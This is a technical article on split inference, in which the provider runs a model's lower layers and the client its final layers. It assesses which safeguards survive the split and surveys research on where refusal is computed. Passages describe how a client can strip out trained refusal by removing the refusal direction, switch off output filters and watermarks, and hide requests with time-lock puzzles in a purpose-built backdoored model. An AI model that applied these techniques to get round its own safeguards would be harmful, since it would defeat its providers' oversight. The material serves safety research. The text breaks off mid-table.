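# What a model provider can still enforce when users run the final layers

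## How a language model is split between a provider and a client

Split inference means running one neural network on two computers. The first computes some of the network's layers and sends the intermediate result to the second, which computes the rest. Researchers use it with large language models, the programs behind chatbots, mostly to save hardware or to keep data private. In one version, the company that owns the model (the provider) computes the layers nearest the input and keeps them secret. The user's machine (the client) computes the final layers and chooses each word of the output.

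Companies that host language models rely on safeguards against misuse, and several of these work in the final steps of the computation. When a model is split, the user can change or replace those steps. Which safeguards the provider can still enforce depends on how the two halves work together.

### Layers, hidden states and the cut

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Mistral 7B, an openly published model, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens and 32 layers. Its embedding table turns each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers. Each layer then takes in one vector per token position and outputs a new one of the same length, called the hidden state. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step transforms each position's vector separately. Fan and Wang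 (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, write this as $h_j = L_j(h_{j-1})$, where layer $j$ takes the output of layer $j-1$ as its input.

After layer 32, a matrix called the output projection turns the last position's hidden state into 32,000 scores, one for each token that could come next. The program then picks one of these tokens, a step called sampling. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest score, while other methods pick at random, with better odds for tokens with higher scores. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit.

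Now put a cut after layer 24. Everything up to the cut is a function $f$:

$$f = L_{24} \circ \cdots \circ L_1 \circ \text{embedding}, \qquad g = \text{projection} \circ L_{32} \circ \cdots \circ L_{25}.$$

The provider runs the lower layers, $f$, and the client runs the remaining layers, $g$, and does the sampling. For a text $x$, $f(x)$ is a list of hidden states, one per token, and the whole model is $g(f(x))$. The choice of layer 24 for the cut is arbitrary, since every hidden state has the same length and the cut can fall between any two layers. An honest client gets the same scores as it would from the unsplit model.

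### One token through the split

When a user types a 100-token prompt, the client sends the tokens to the provider, which computes $f$ on all of them in one pass (called prefill) and returns 100 hidden states. The provider must return all 100 because attention in the client layers uses every earlier position. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026), which describes a working split of Mistral 7B, reports that at two bytes per number, a hidden state takes about 8 kilobytes and a prompt of this length takes about 800 kilobytes.

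The client then runs layers 25 to 32 and the output projection, and picks token 101. To pick the next token, it needs the hidden state at position 101, which only the provider can compute. So the client sends the token's ID to the provider, which runs $f$ on that one token and returns one hidden state. The loop repeats for token 102.

A layer's attention step needs two stored vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier position. The attention cache holds these vectors so that neither side has to reprocess the earlier text for each new token. The provider keeps the cache for layers 1 to 24, and the client keeps it for layers 25 to 32. Cunningham also kept the cache with the layers that use it, because it grows with the text and sending it between the two sides would soon make up most of the traffic. His server can roll its cache back to an earlier point, which he needed for a speed-up in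 which the client guesses several tokens ahead and discards the wrong ones.

The loop is slow. Cunningham measured about 120 milliseconds per token, including 77 for the network round trip. That is roughly 8 tokens a second, compared with 39 when his local graphics card ran the whole model. His system sends hidden states in both directions. A client that holds only the final layers sends up a token number, which fits in two bytes, but this would save little time because most of the delay comes from the trip itself.

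The same dependence gives the provider some leverage, because it can decide before each token whether to send the next hidden state. A check at that point is called a gate. A gate can use the prompt, the tokens the client feeds back and the provider's hidden states, but it has no access to the client's computation. The client can also show the user a different token from the one it feeds back.

### Three arrangements

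In most published splits, the client runs the first layers of the model, not the last. In the two-part split that Fan and Wang describe, the client holds the embedding table and the first few layers, while the server holds the rest of the model, including the output projection, and chooses each token. The provider still controls the output, so these systems offer little evidence about a client that holds the final layers.

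The U-shaped split comes closer, giving the client both ends of the model and the provider the middle. *Λ-Split* (2023) applied it to text generation, with a few layers at the head and tail on the user's device and the large body in the cloud. In *RAC*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write the model as $f_{\text{tail}} \circ f_{\text{middle}} \circ f_{\text{head}}$, and the local tail produces the scores and samples the next token.

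Developers also use the U-shape for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* that the correct answers in this training are the input text shifted by one token, so a server that computed the training error would hold the private text. Keeping the last layers on the client avoids this but doubles the traffic. In *FedSEA-LLaMA* (2025), for example, the client computes the error and updates its own final blocks. Client layers in these systems therefore normally come to differ from the provider's original, which is not a sign of an attack.

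Evidence from U-shaped systems applies to whatever happens above the upper cut, because the client controls the final layers and the sampling in both cases. It is a poor guide to what the provider can check. The server in a U-shaped system runs the middle layers, so it receives vectors, which an ordinary text classifier cannot process, whereas a provider that runs the lower layers receives plain tokens.

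In a third arrangement, the entire model is on the customer's premises, and secure hardware seals off part of it. In *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) propose sealing a few of the bottom layers and leaving the rest open for the customer to adapt. The customer's machine receives the sealed layers' output vectors and can alter everything above those layers, so this is the nearest published match to a client with only the final layers. However, the sealing is meant to prevent copying of the model, not misuse. Because the hardware is in the customer's building, it does not report to the developer or stop working when the developer closes an account unless someone builds in those functions.

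### Reasons for splitting

Researchers most often cite privacy as the reason to split a model. Hospitals, law firms and defence contractors want to use large models without handing over their text. Cunningham's design serves them because it keeps the embedding table on the local machine. Privacy is the weakest reason for a split when the provider holds the lower layers, because a provider that computes $f$ from the first layer up must receive every token of the prompt and, as the client sends back generated tokens, most of the answer.

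Cost is a better reason to split a model. Phones and office machines cannot hold large models. *Mobile Edge Intelligence for Large Language Models* (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that industry efforts to run models on devices kept to fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Google's Gemini Nano for phones had 1.8 or 3.25 billion. In Cunningham's split of Mistral 7B, the local part consisted of four layers, the embedding table and the output projection, and took 2 gigabytes of graphics memory. Organisations that can afford the hardware often run the whole model themselves. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026) cites a market estimate that on-premises equipment made up 15.9% of world spending on AI infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025, and gives privacy and low running costs as the attractions. Some of those buyers would presumably accept a split if it gave them a stronger model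 than they can download.

Splitting a model is a compromise between customisation and secrecy. The customer can fine-tune its layers on its own data, while the owner keeps the remaining weights (the numbers set during training, which make the model valuable) off the customer's machines. The choice of where to split is partly commercial, because each extra layer handed over gives the customer more to adapt but leaves less for a copyist to reconstruct.

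There is also a safety argument for splitting a model. *Structured access*, a 2022 case for provider-side control, observes that a user with a local copy can fine-tune it or edit the code to remove safety features. After a full release, people can use the model without going through the developer, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that usage monitoring and identity checks then fall to the platforms that distribute the model and the firms that build on it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, consider "split deployment" as a step between closed and open release, during which a developer can watch how people use a model before publishing all of it. They add that most research on splitting has focused instead on small devices and the privacy of inputs, and that nobody yet understands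 well how hard the private layers are to copy.

### What the client can and cannot do

In the privacy literature, the server is the potential attacker. Cunningham, like Fan and Wang, assumes a server that follows the protocol but tries to work out the user's text. Assessing a provider's safeguards calls for the opposite assumption, that the provider's machines can be trusted and the client may be hostile.

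A hostile client can replace $g$ with any program. It holds the original client layers, so it can edit them, retrain them or swap in a different network. It can feed back any token, including one to which $g$ assigned almost no probability. It can also branch the conversation by returning to an earlier point and trying another continuation. Even if the provider refuses to roll back its cache, the client can open a new session and resend the text up to the branching point.

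The client can also keep the hidden states. A conversation of 1,000 tokens yields about 8 megabytes of vectors, each paired with the text that produced it. The client could use this data to train new client layers or an imitation of $f$.

The client cannot read or change the weights of $f$, and it can affect the provider's cache only through the tokens it sends. It can get a genuine hidden state only by requesting one from the provider.

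### The safeguards of an ordinary hosted service

In an ordinary hosted service, the user sends and receives text, and the provider runs every step in between. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, sorts technical safeguards into three groups: methods that make the model safer during development, monitoring and control while the model is in use, and tools such as watermarks that help people trace AI models and their output.

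Refusal belongs to the first group. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a harmful request. Developers train models to refuse by fine-tuning them, commonly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards outputs that human raters approve of. Refusal has no module of its own. The same 32 layers produce both refusals and harmful answers, so a diagram of the split cannot show which side of the cut the behaviour sits on, and researchers have to find out by experiment.

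For the other safeguards the diagram is more informative:

| Safeguard | What it does in a hosted service | Who runs that step in the split |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | A classifier reads the prompt and blocks harmful ones | Provider |
| Trained refusal | The model declines a harmful request | Both, in unknown shares |
| Output filter | A classifier reads the answer before the user does | Client; the provider can read only fed-back tokens |
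| Sampling rules | Limits on randomness, bans on certain tokens | Client |
| Watermark | A faint statistical pattern in the choice of tokens, which marks the text as machine-made | Client |
| Logging | A record of use for later investigation | Provider, for prompts and fed-back tokens |
| Rate limit | A cap on requests per account | Provider |
| Account closure | An end to service for abusive users | Provider |

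Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues call external filters "trivial" for users of these models to disable, and note that a watermark applied during sampling depends on a special decoding algorithm that the user can switch off. Filtering and sampling are in the client's rows, so a client in a split can also disable the filters and the watermark.

MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, warns that an attacker can alter or remove any check on the client's side, and advises designers to repeat each such check on the server. A provider of lower layers can follow that advice only in part, because it receives just the tokens the client chooses to report, not the finished text. MITRE says client-side checks still have some minor uses, such as helping to detect attacks, since input that an honest client would have rejected may be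 a sign of one. Similarly, a provider could treat a fed-back token that the original $g$ would hardly ever pick as a warning sign, though a customer with legitimately fine-tuned layers might also send such tokens.

Protections in this setting are of two kinds. A guarantee holds against every program the client could run. For example, a provider can guarantee that no account receives more than 50,000 hidden states a day, because it does the counting itself and the client's software can't affect the count. Weaker safeguards fail against some clients but make an attack take more money, skill, data or time. Casper and colleagues place all resistance to fine-tuning in this weaker class. They write that an attacker who trains long enough on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a defence can only make the work onerous. Even where a model withstands thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning,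 they observe, the attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

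## What can be proved about a client free to replace the final layers

Some limits on the provider follow from how the model is split and hold for any model. Others depend on language-model theorems whose conditions a real system may not meet.

### The replacement argument

Suppose the provider has trained the client layers $g$ so that $g(f(x))$ is a refusal for a dangerous prompt $x$. The client can instead run another program $g'$ on the same hidden states to get $g'(f(x))$, and nothing the provider established about $g$ has to hold for $g'$.

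Let $P$ be any property that the provider wants its outputs to have, such as containing no recipe for a nerve agent, and let $y$ be a text that lacks it. Suppose the client replaces the final layers with a program $g'$ that ignores its input and prints $y$. Then $g'(f(x))$ lacks $P$ for every prompt $x$ and every possible $f$. The argument fails only for properties that every text has.

A client that can already write $y$ gains nothing from the provider, so the example is harmless in itself. But it shows that a provider should not be asked for a promise about the final text, because it can at most limit the client's gain, meaning what the client can produce with the hidden states but not without them. That gain depends on $f$, on which hidden states the provider releases, and on what the client already has, including any open-weight model it can download.

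Encrypting the hidden states, or otherwise making them readable only by the original $g$, would not stop the client from using a replacement $g'$. The client holds $g$, including any key or decoding step it contains, and can copy these into $g'$. Sealed hardware around $g$ would prevent the copying, but then the client would no longer control the final layers.

The argument puts no price on building a useful $g'$. Only experiments can settle that.

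### What the hidden state adds for a client who knows the prompt

The client typed the prompt, so it may seem odd that a vector computed from the prompt could give it anything new. Classical information theory makes this look impossible. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures, in bits, how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. If $X$ is the prompt, $Y$ is the answer the client wants and $f$ is a fixed, known function, the data processing inequality gives

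$$I(f(X);Y) \le I(X;Y).$$

No computation on the prompt can add to the information it contains about the answer. Hidden states are still clearly useful, for two reasons.

One is that the client does not know $f$. Write $W$ for the secret weights of the lower layers. For a given prompt $x$, the hidden state $f_W(x)$ depends on those weights, and the same inequality now gives

$$I(Y; f_W(x) \mid x) \le I(Y; W \mid x).$$

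The hidden state can supply facts about the answer that the prompt lacks, but no more of them than the weights contain. For example, a prompt asking for the boiling point of a compound does not include the number, but the weights may contain it if it appeared in the training text.

The other reason is that $f$ has already done part of the computation. Shannon's measure of information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) replaces it with a measure that counts only what a restricted family of programs can extract. Under this measure, computation can create information. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) gives encryption as an example. Encrypting a text leaves its Shannon information unchanged, because an unlimited reader could decrypt it, but a limited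 model can no longer use that information until the text is decrypted. Similarly, the lower layers turn the client's prompt into a form from which a much smaller program can reach the answer.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the larger example of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play games from their rules, with no human data. The rules are short and determine everything, so by the classical measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing. But its weights are large, and it plays better than any human.

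Stored knowledge and finished computation need different defences. Removing a fact from the weights lowers the bound $I(Y;W \mid x)$. The bound does not cover an answer that someone could work out from the prompt, and $f$ can still compute such an answer.

### Why the prompt survives in the hidden state

A provider might hope that the lower layers discard the dangerous part of a request before the cut. Some parts of a transformer, the type of network behind these models, discard information. For example, LayerNorm, a rescaling step in many transformers, subtracts the average of a vector's numbers from each number, so two vectors that differ by the same amount in every coordinate produce the same output.

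Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that such losses almost never merge two prompts. A function is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the final layer's hidden state at the last token of prompt $s$, in a model with weights $\theta$. They show that, with probability one,

$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T),$$

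where $\theta_T$ are the weights after $T$ steps of training. The theorem has these conditions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, in which each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.
- Its components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Nikolaou and colleagues checked the activation functions of 18 well-known models, including Llama 3, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek-V3, and all 18 qualify.
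- The developer draws the starting weights at random from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof starts with two prompts and the squared distance between their hidden states, as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. Random starting weights therefore separate the pair with probability one. There are only finitely many prompts up to the maximum length, so the same holds for all pairs at once. A gradient step cannot map a region of weights with positive volume into a set of measure zero, so training does not create collisions.

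With LayerNorm, two prompts collide only if their vectors differ by exactly the same amount in all 4,096 coordinates. The vectors are scattered points in a continuous space, so a match this exact does not happen by chance.

The result also holds for a cut at any depth. The layers above the cut compute the final states from the hidden states that cross it, so two prompts with identical states at the cut would also have identical final states. This argument applies to the states at all positions taken together, which is what the client receives. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) treats the last token's state at each layer separately and reaches the same conclusion, except in degenerate cases where two prompts produce the same state whatever the weights.

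The proof only partly covers real models. Von Strauss notes that it does not cover gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each training step) or low-precision training, both of which are common. A designer can also force a collision by giving two tokens the same embedding. In tests, however, Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no collisions. The closest pair in Mistral 7B was 0.187 apart at the middle layer and 1.274 apart at the last layer, far above their collision threshold of 0.000001. Von Strauss found no collisions when he rounded the hidden states to 8 bits per number and a few when he rounded to 4 bits.

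The hidden states that the client receives are therefore guaranteed to differ between a harmful prompt and a harmless one, and a provider can probe the same states for that difference. Experiments are needed to determine how well probes detect it. The theorem also applies to an untrained network with random weights, whose hidden states identify the prompt even though the network contains no information about chemistry or any other subject. Injectivity therefore does not establish whether a hidden state contains anything useful for answering the prompt.

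Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers the prompt from the hidden states one token at a time, from left to right. At each position, it keeps the earlier tokens fixed and runs the layers on candidate tokens from the vocabulary until the result matches the observed state. Recovering a prompt of $T$ tokens with a vocabulary $\mathcal V$ takes at most $T|\mathcal V|$ trials, or 3.2 million for 100 tokens in Mistral 7B, and a search guided by gradients needs far fewer. Recovery still works on noisy states if the error at each position is less than half the smallest gap between the candidates' states.

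*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that injectivity guarantees a single right answer, but that computing it efficiently is difficult. SipIt needs to run the layers below the cut, which the client doesn't have. The client has little use for it except to uncover text that the provider adds to the prompt, such as secret instructions. The algorithm matters more in splits where the server receives vectors and the user wants to keep the text private.

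### How much fits in one hidden state

Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. At 16 bits per number, one hidden state takes up

$$4{,}096 \times 16 = 65{,}536 \text{ bits},$$

while naming one token takes $\log_2 128{,}256 \approx 17$ bits. By this count a single hidden state has room for about 3,860 tokens.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much of a vector's theoretical capacity a model can use. They froze the model and adjusted one input vector until the model reproduced a chosen text from it. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced up to 1,568 tokens of ordinary prose with at least 99% accuracy, and up to 792 tokens of random words. After subtracting the prose that the model could predict without the vector, they attributed about 1,094 tokens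 on average to the vector, which is 28% of its theoretical capacity. They optimised these vectors to hold text and used them as input to the whole model, so the result is weak evidence of how much an ordinary hidden state at a cut contains.

Because hidden states can carry more information than token choices, they change how much a client can receive under a usage limit. An account with a daily quota of 50,000 tokens at a hosted service receives at most about 106 kilobytes of information in token choices. The same quota in hidden states comes to about 410 megabytes. A client that wants to imitate $f$ therefore gets a much richer training example from each request.

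But most of that space holds no secrets. If the client knows the weights and the prompt is one token long, the hidden state can take only 128,256 values, so it holds at most 17 bits of information however many numbers it contains. After $t$ tokens the limit is $17t$ bits, all of which the client already has because it chose the tokens. Anything new in the vector comes from weights the client doesn't know or from computation it would otherwise have to do. Whether the client can use this new information depends on the program it runs, as in the encryption example.

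### What the token loop leaves the provider

The provider's remaining leverage comes from the token loop, and the order of events in it limits what a gate can do. Let the prompt have $n$ tokens and the client's answer be $y_1, \ldots, y_m$, and write $h_i$ for the hidden state at position $i$:

| Provider has received | Provider releases | Client then picks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | $h_1, \ldots, h_n$ | $y_1$ |
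| Prompt, $y_1$ | $h_{n+1}$ | $y_2$ |
| Prompt, $y_1, \ldots, y_{m-1}$ | $h_{n+m-1}$ | $y_m$, which it never sends |

A gate must release or withhold each hidden state before the provider receives the token that the client produces from it, and the provider never receives the last token. A hosted service can hold back a whole answer until a filter has checked it, but a provider that runs only the earlier layers cannot take back a hidden state it has already sent.

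This delay may not matter much for a long answer. If the gate closes after the first 50 tokens of a 500-token set of instructions, the client has only those 50 and must produce the rest with its own resources. The delay is more serious for short answers, because a yes, a digit or the letter of a multiple-choice option takes one token, and the gate's decision can depend only on the prompt.

The provider has a copy of the original $g$, so it could run the whole model before releasing anything to see what an unmodified client would answer. If that answer is a refusal, the provider has good reason to withhold the state, since a modified client might get something else from it. This restores some of an output filter's value, but the provider has to run every layer, which defeats the purpose of a split meant to save computing costs. Running $g$ also doesn't directly show what $g'$ would produce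 from the same state.

The tokens the provider receives may differ from the text the user sees. But $f$ computes each new state from those tokens, so a client that wants the full help of the lower layers has to feed back something close to the text it is writing. If it is writing a set of instructions but feeds back a poem, the later states continue the poem, and the client has to keep track of the instructions by itself. This suggests that fed-back tokens will often be informative, but doesn't guarantee that they will be in any particular conversation.

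### A proof that fast filters miss some harmful prompts

The prompt is the only text that the provider always receives in full before it releases anything, so a perfect check on prompts would solve much of the problem. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that no such check that runs much faster than the model it protects can work for every model.

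Their proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that nobody can solve without a set number of steps, even with many computers working in parallel. The standard construction multiplies two secret primes to get $n$, picks a number $r$, and asks for

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n.$$

A solver starts with $r$ and squares it $t$ times. The creator knows the primes $p$ and $q$, so can first reduce the exponent $2^t$ modulo $(p-1)(q-1)$. With $p=7$, $q=11$, $r=2$ and $t=10$, the solver needs ten squarings modulo 77 to get 16. The creator divides $2^{10}=1{,}024$ by 60, takes the remainder 4, and gets the same answer by computing $2^4$. The shortcut saves an enormous amount of work when the primes are hundreds of digits long and $t$ is large. No one has proved that solvers lack a shortcut, but cryptographers have relied on that assumption for decades.

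Ball and colleagues use such a puzzle to hide a harmful request. A language model that writes innocent prompts uses random bits to choose each word. In the proof, an attacker replaces those bits with a puzzle and an encrypted request, which look random to anyone who has not solved the puzzle. The resulting prompt reads like any other innocent one. A specially built model $M'$ recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. On ordinary prompts, $M'$ almost always behaves exactly like $M$, the model they built it from.

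The formal theorem covers every model $M$ and every source of innocent prompts with enough variety. For each such pair, there is a modified model $M'$ of this kind and a number $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 such that no filter running in time much less than $t^{\varepsilon}$ can tell the harmful prompts from innocent ones much better than by guessing. If $\varepsilon$ were one half and the model ran for a million steps, this limit would apply to filters that ran for far fewer than a thousand. Such a filter must let the harmful prompts through or block innocent ones as well.

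The claim is that some model defeats every fast filter. It does not show that Mistral 7B or any other trained model does so. Ball and colleagues concede that their $M'$ may look contrived, but argue that a single counterexample is enough because an outside party who cannot inspect a model needs a filter that works for all models. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes too far in extending the result to any filter-based system, because the prompt theorem does not cover filters with resources close to the model's. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the conference version, concludes that filtering requires computing resources comparable to the model's own and access to its weights and architecture.

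A split provider can come close to meeting both requirements. If its gate is a small classifier that reads the prompt before $f$ runs, the theorem applies as it would to a hosted service. If the gate instead reads the hidden states that $f$ has computed, it can use the results of all the lower layers' computation. With a cut after layer 24 of 32, that is three quarters of the model's layers, whereas the theorem requires a gap that grows with $t$. If $f$ had decoded a hidden request, the decoded request would be available to this gate. The theorem does not rule this gate out, but that is no evidence that it works.

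The client can, however, add any amount of computation above the cut, so the gate may be far weaker than $f$ and $g'$ together. This matters less for prompts than it might seem. If only $g'$ can recover a hidden request, the lower layers have processed only the innocent cover text, and the hidden states contain little that helps answer the real request. To get help from $f$, the client has to put its question in a form that $f$ can process. It could still divide a harmful project into questions that each look harmless and combine the answers itself, which requires neither cryptography nor a split model. Ball and colleagues attribute this idea, called mosaic prompts, to earlier work by Glukhov and co-authors.

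Extra computation matters more on the output side. In a second theorem, Ball and colleagues construct a model whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can tell from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model, because the harm appears only after much further computation. They conclude that output filters fail when they can use less computation than the end user. In a split, the hidden states are the output and the client is an end user with no fixed limit on computing time. The theorem again depends on a model built to hide harm. A provider that trained $f$ itself has some reason to think $f$ is not such a model, unless someone has tampered with the training.

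### Which ordinary safeguards remain

These arguments settle most entries in the list of a hosted service's safeguards. "Kept" here means the split itself does not weaken the safeguard, which may already have been imperfect.

| Safeguard | Status in the split | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | Kept | The provider still reads every prompt before it releases a state |
| Trained refusal | Weakened | The client can remove any part of it that lies in $g$; experiments must show how much lies in $f$ |
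| Output filter | Weakened | It can read only fed-back tokens, one step late, and these may differ from the real answer |
| Sampling rules | Lost | The client chooses the tokens |
| Watermark in the choice of tokens | Lost | The client chooses the tokens |
| Logging | Weakened | The record of prompts is complete, but the record of answers is unreliable |
| Rate limit | Kept | The provider counts the states it sends, though each one reveals more than a token does |
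| Account closure | Kept | The client gets no new states, but keeps the old ones and its own layers |

To enforce more than this, a provider has to act on the hidden state itself, by withholding it, corrupting it, or making sure that $f$ never contained the dangerous knowledge.

Withholding is the only one of these measures that leaves the client with no state to process, whatever $g'$ it runs. It works only if the gate recognises a harmful request before the provider sends the states needed to answer it. For a one-token answer, the gate must decide from the prompt alone.

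Corrupting the state means removing the useful information from the vector before sending it. Reversible scrambling is not enough, because the client can learn to undo it. Adding random noise does destroy information, but the closest evidence suggests that it is hard to destroy the right information. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tested 1,536 designs of Gaussian noise on hidden states and found none that kept the model moderately useful while moderately hiding the prompt. On Mistral 7B, one design cut a simple attacker's success at identifying the prompt to 7%, compared with 93 to 95% for other designs with the same effect on the model's predictions. But an attacker who accounted for the shape of the noise succeeded 100% of the time. Bell had more success with a new architecture trained from scratch, though it was a worse language model.

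His experiments are about hiding a prompt. Here the client already knows the prompt, so the experiments apply to hiding knowledge only by analogy. They are most relevant to a provider that corrupts every state. A provider that corrupts states only for harmful requests doesn't need to keep those states useful, but it must identify harmful requests as reliably as a provider that withholds the states.

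A provider that leaves the knowledge out of $f$ does not need a gate. If the weights contain no information about the answer, the bound $I(Y;W \mid x)$ is zero, and no $g'$ can extract the answer from them. Developers try to keep the knowledge out by filtering the training data. The client can still supply the missing facts, in the prompt or in its own layers, and use the lower layers to reason about them.

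## Experiments on where in the network refusal is computed

The provider keeps only as much of a model's trained refusal as the lower layers produce. The experiments in this section tested which layers produce refusal. The researchers worked with whole models and could change any part of them, so their results only indirectly predict how much refusal the provider would keep after a given cut. Most of the experiments number layers from 0, so cutting a 32-layer model at half depth leaves layers 0 to 15 with the provider.

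### Three ways to locate a behaviour

One method is to record the model's hidden states while it processes harmful and harmless prompts, then train a probe (a small classifier) on them to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. If the probe succeeds at some layer, the hidden states there contain information about whether a prompt is harmful, but the model may not use it to refuse.

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) show how wide this gap can be. They scored probes by the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes on three models with safety training scored 0.946 to 0.976. Probes on their base models, which had general training but no safety training, scored 0.907 to 0.944. A classifier given only which words each prompt contained scored 0.834 to 0.846. Most of what a probe detects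 is therefore present before anyone trains the model to refuse.

A second method is to change the hidden states while the model runs. Let $\hat r$ be a direction, written as a vector of length one. Removing it from a hidden state $h$, or adding a chosen amount $\alpha$ of it, gives

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' = h + \alpha \hat r.$$

If refusals stop when researchers remove the direction $\hat r$ but continue when they remove a random direction, then refusal depends on whatever information $\hat r$ carries. This is causal evidence, which a probe can't provide. It doesn't show where the network computes refusal, because the layer tested may only be passing on what earlier layers computed.

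The third method is to copy some of a safety-trained model's weights into a base model with the same architecture and count how often the hybrid refuses. This shows which weights are enough to make the base model refuse, but not how they do it. Of the three methods, this is the closest to a split model, because a hybrid with safety-trained lower layers and base upper layers is what a client would have after replacing its own layers with ones that never had safety training.

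### The refusal direction

In 2024 Arditi and co-authors reported that a single direction controlled refusal in 13 open chat models. They averaged the hidden states for harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted:

$$r = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{harmful}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{harmless}).$$

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" identifies a direction in each model's internal activations that controls refusal. The models answered harmful requests when this direction was removed and refused harmless ones when it was added. A small edit to the weights makes the removal permanent, and free software now automates that edit.

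Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the removal on OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developer also publishes its intermediate versions. Refusals fell from 25% to zero, while the model's judgements of moral scenarios hardly changed. This is a limited test because the starting refusal rate was low. The closest precursor he found in the base model had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with the final refusal direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Together with the probe scores for base models, this suggests that the ability to recognise harm is largely in place before safety training, which mostly adds a link from that recognition to refusing.

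*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) summarises several later studies that found more than one direction. Wollschläger and co-authors found multiple independent directions that affect refusal. Another group found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, at different token positions. Joad and co-authors extracted a direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal in two models. Steering along any of them had a similar effect on whether the model refused, and the directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. On that evidence, refusal has several components, but someone who wants to suppress it may not need to distinguish them.

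Removing refusal-related features from a model's hidden states doesn't always stop it from refusing. Khindkar and Povarova studied Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 42-layer chat model from Google, using a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands, some with a recognisable meaning. When they switched off the 250 features at layer 20 most associated with harmful requests, refusals of those requests fell from 100% to 55%. The model still refused or deflected every question about its own hidden instructions. Switching off a different 250 features cut refusals of those questions to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. They used about 20 prompts of each kind and intervened at only one layer, whereas Arditi and co-authors removed their refusal direction at every layer. The model could therefore have kept refusing 55% of harmful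 requests because of a second mechanism, or just because the intervention was weaker.

Model families also differ in what triggers a refusal. Reblitz-Richardson found that refusal in OLMo-3 depended on a narrow signal of harm, while in Llama 3.1 it depended on broader moral content. GPT-OSS-20B is an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning could change whether it refused. If such a model were split between provider and client, the client would choose the reasoning tokens, whichever layer the split came after.

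A client cannot remove the refusal direction from the lower layers, so it matters whether removing it from the upper layers alone still stops refusal. Lee and colleagues tested this by removing the direction only from the layers above a chosen point. The model stopped refusing wherever they set that point, even when they removed the direction at the final layer alone. The direction was still present in the last hidden state, and refusal depended on it there.

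### The safety-layers study and its freezing proposal

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, argued that a small block of neighbouring layers in the middle of a model is mainly responsible for telling malicious prompts from normal ones. They first compared hidden states at the last token of each prompt. At each layer, they measured the similarity between the states for two normal prompts, and between those for a normal prompt and a malicious one. A clear gap between the two measurements appeared in the middle layers. The base versions of the models showed no such gap, so the researchers concluded that safety training had created it. They could not make this comparison for Phi-3 because Microsoft had not released its base version.

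This seems to conflict with the finding that probes separated the same kinds of prompt almost as well in base models as in trained ones. But cosine similarity compares whole vectors, so it can miss a difference confined to a few directions, which a probe is trained to find. Safety training may enlarge a difference already present in the base model.

To find the edges of the block, the researchers multiplied the weights in a run of layers by a number slightly above 1 and counted how often the model refused harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a computer process. They then extended the run one layer at a time. An added layer that raised the count belonged to the block, and one that lowered it did not. They found these blocks:

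| Model | Number of layers | Safety layers | Approximate share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 6 to 12 | 19% to 41% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 32 | 6 to 14 | 19% to 47% |
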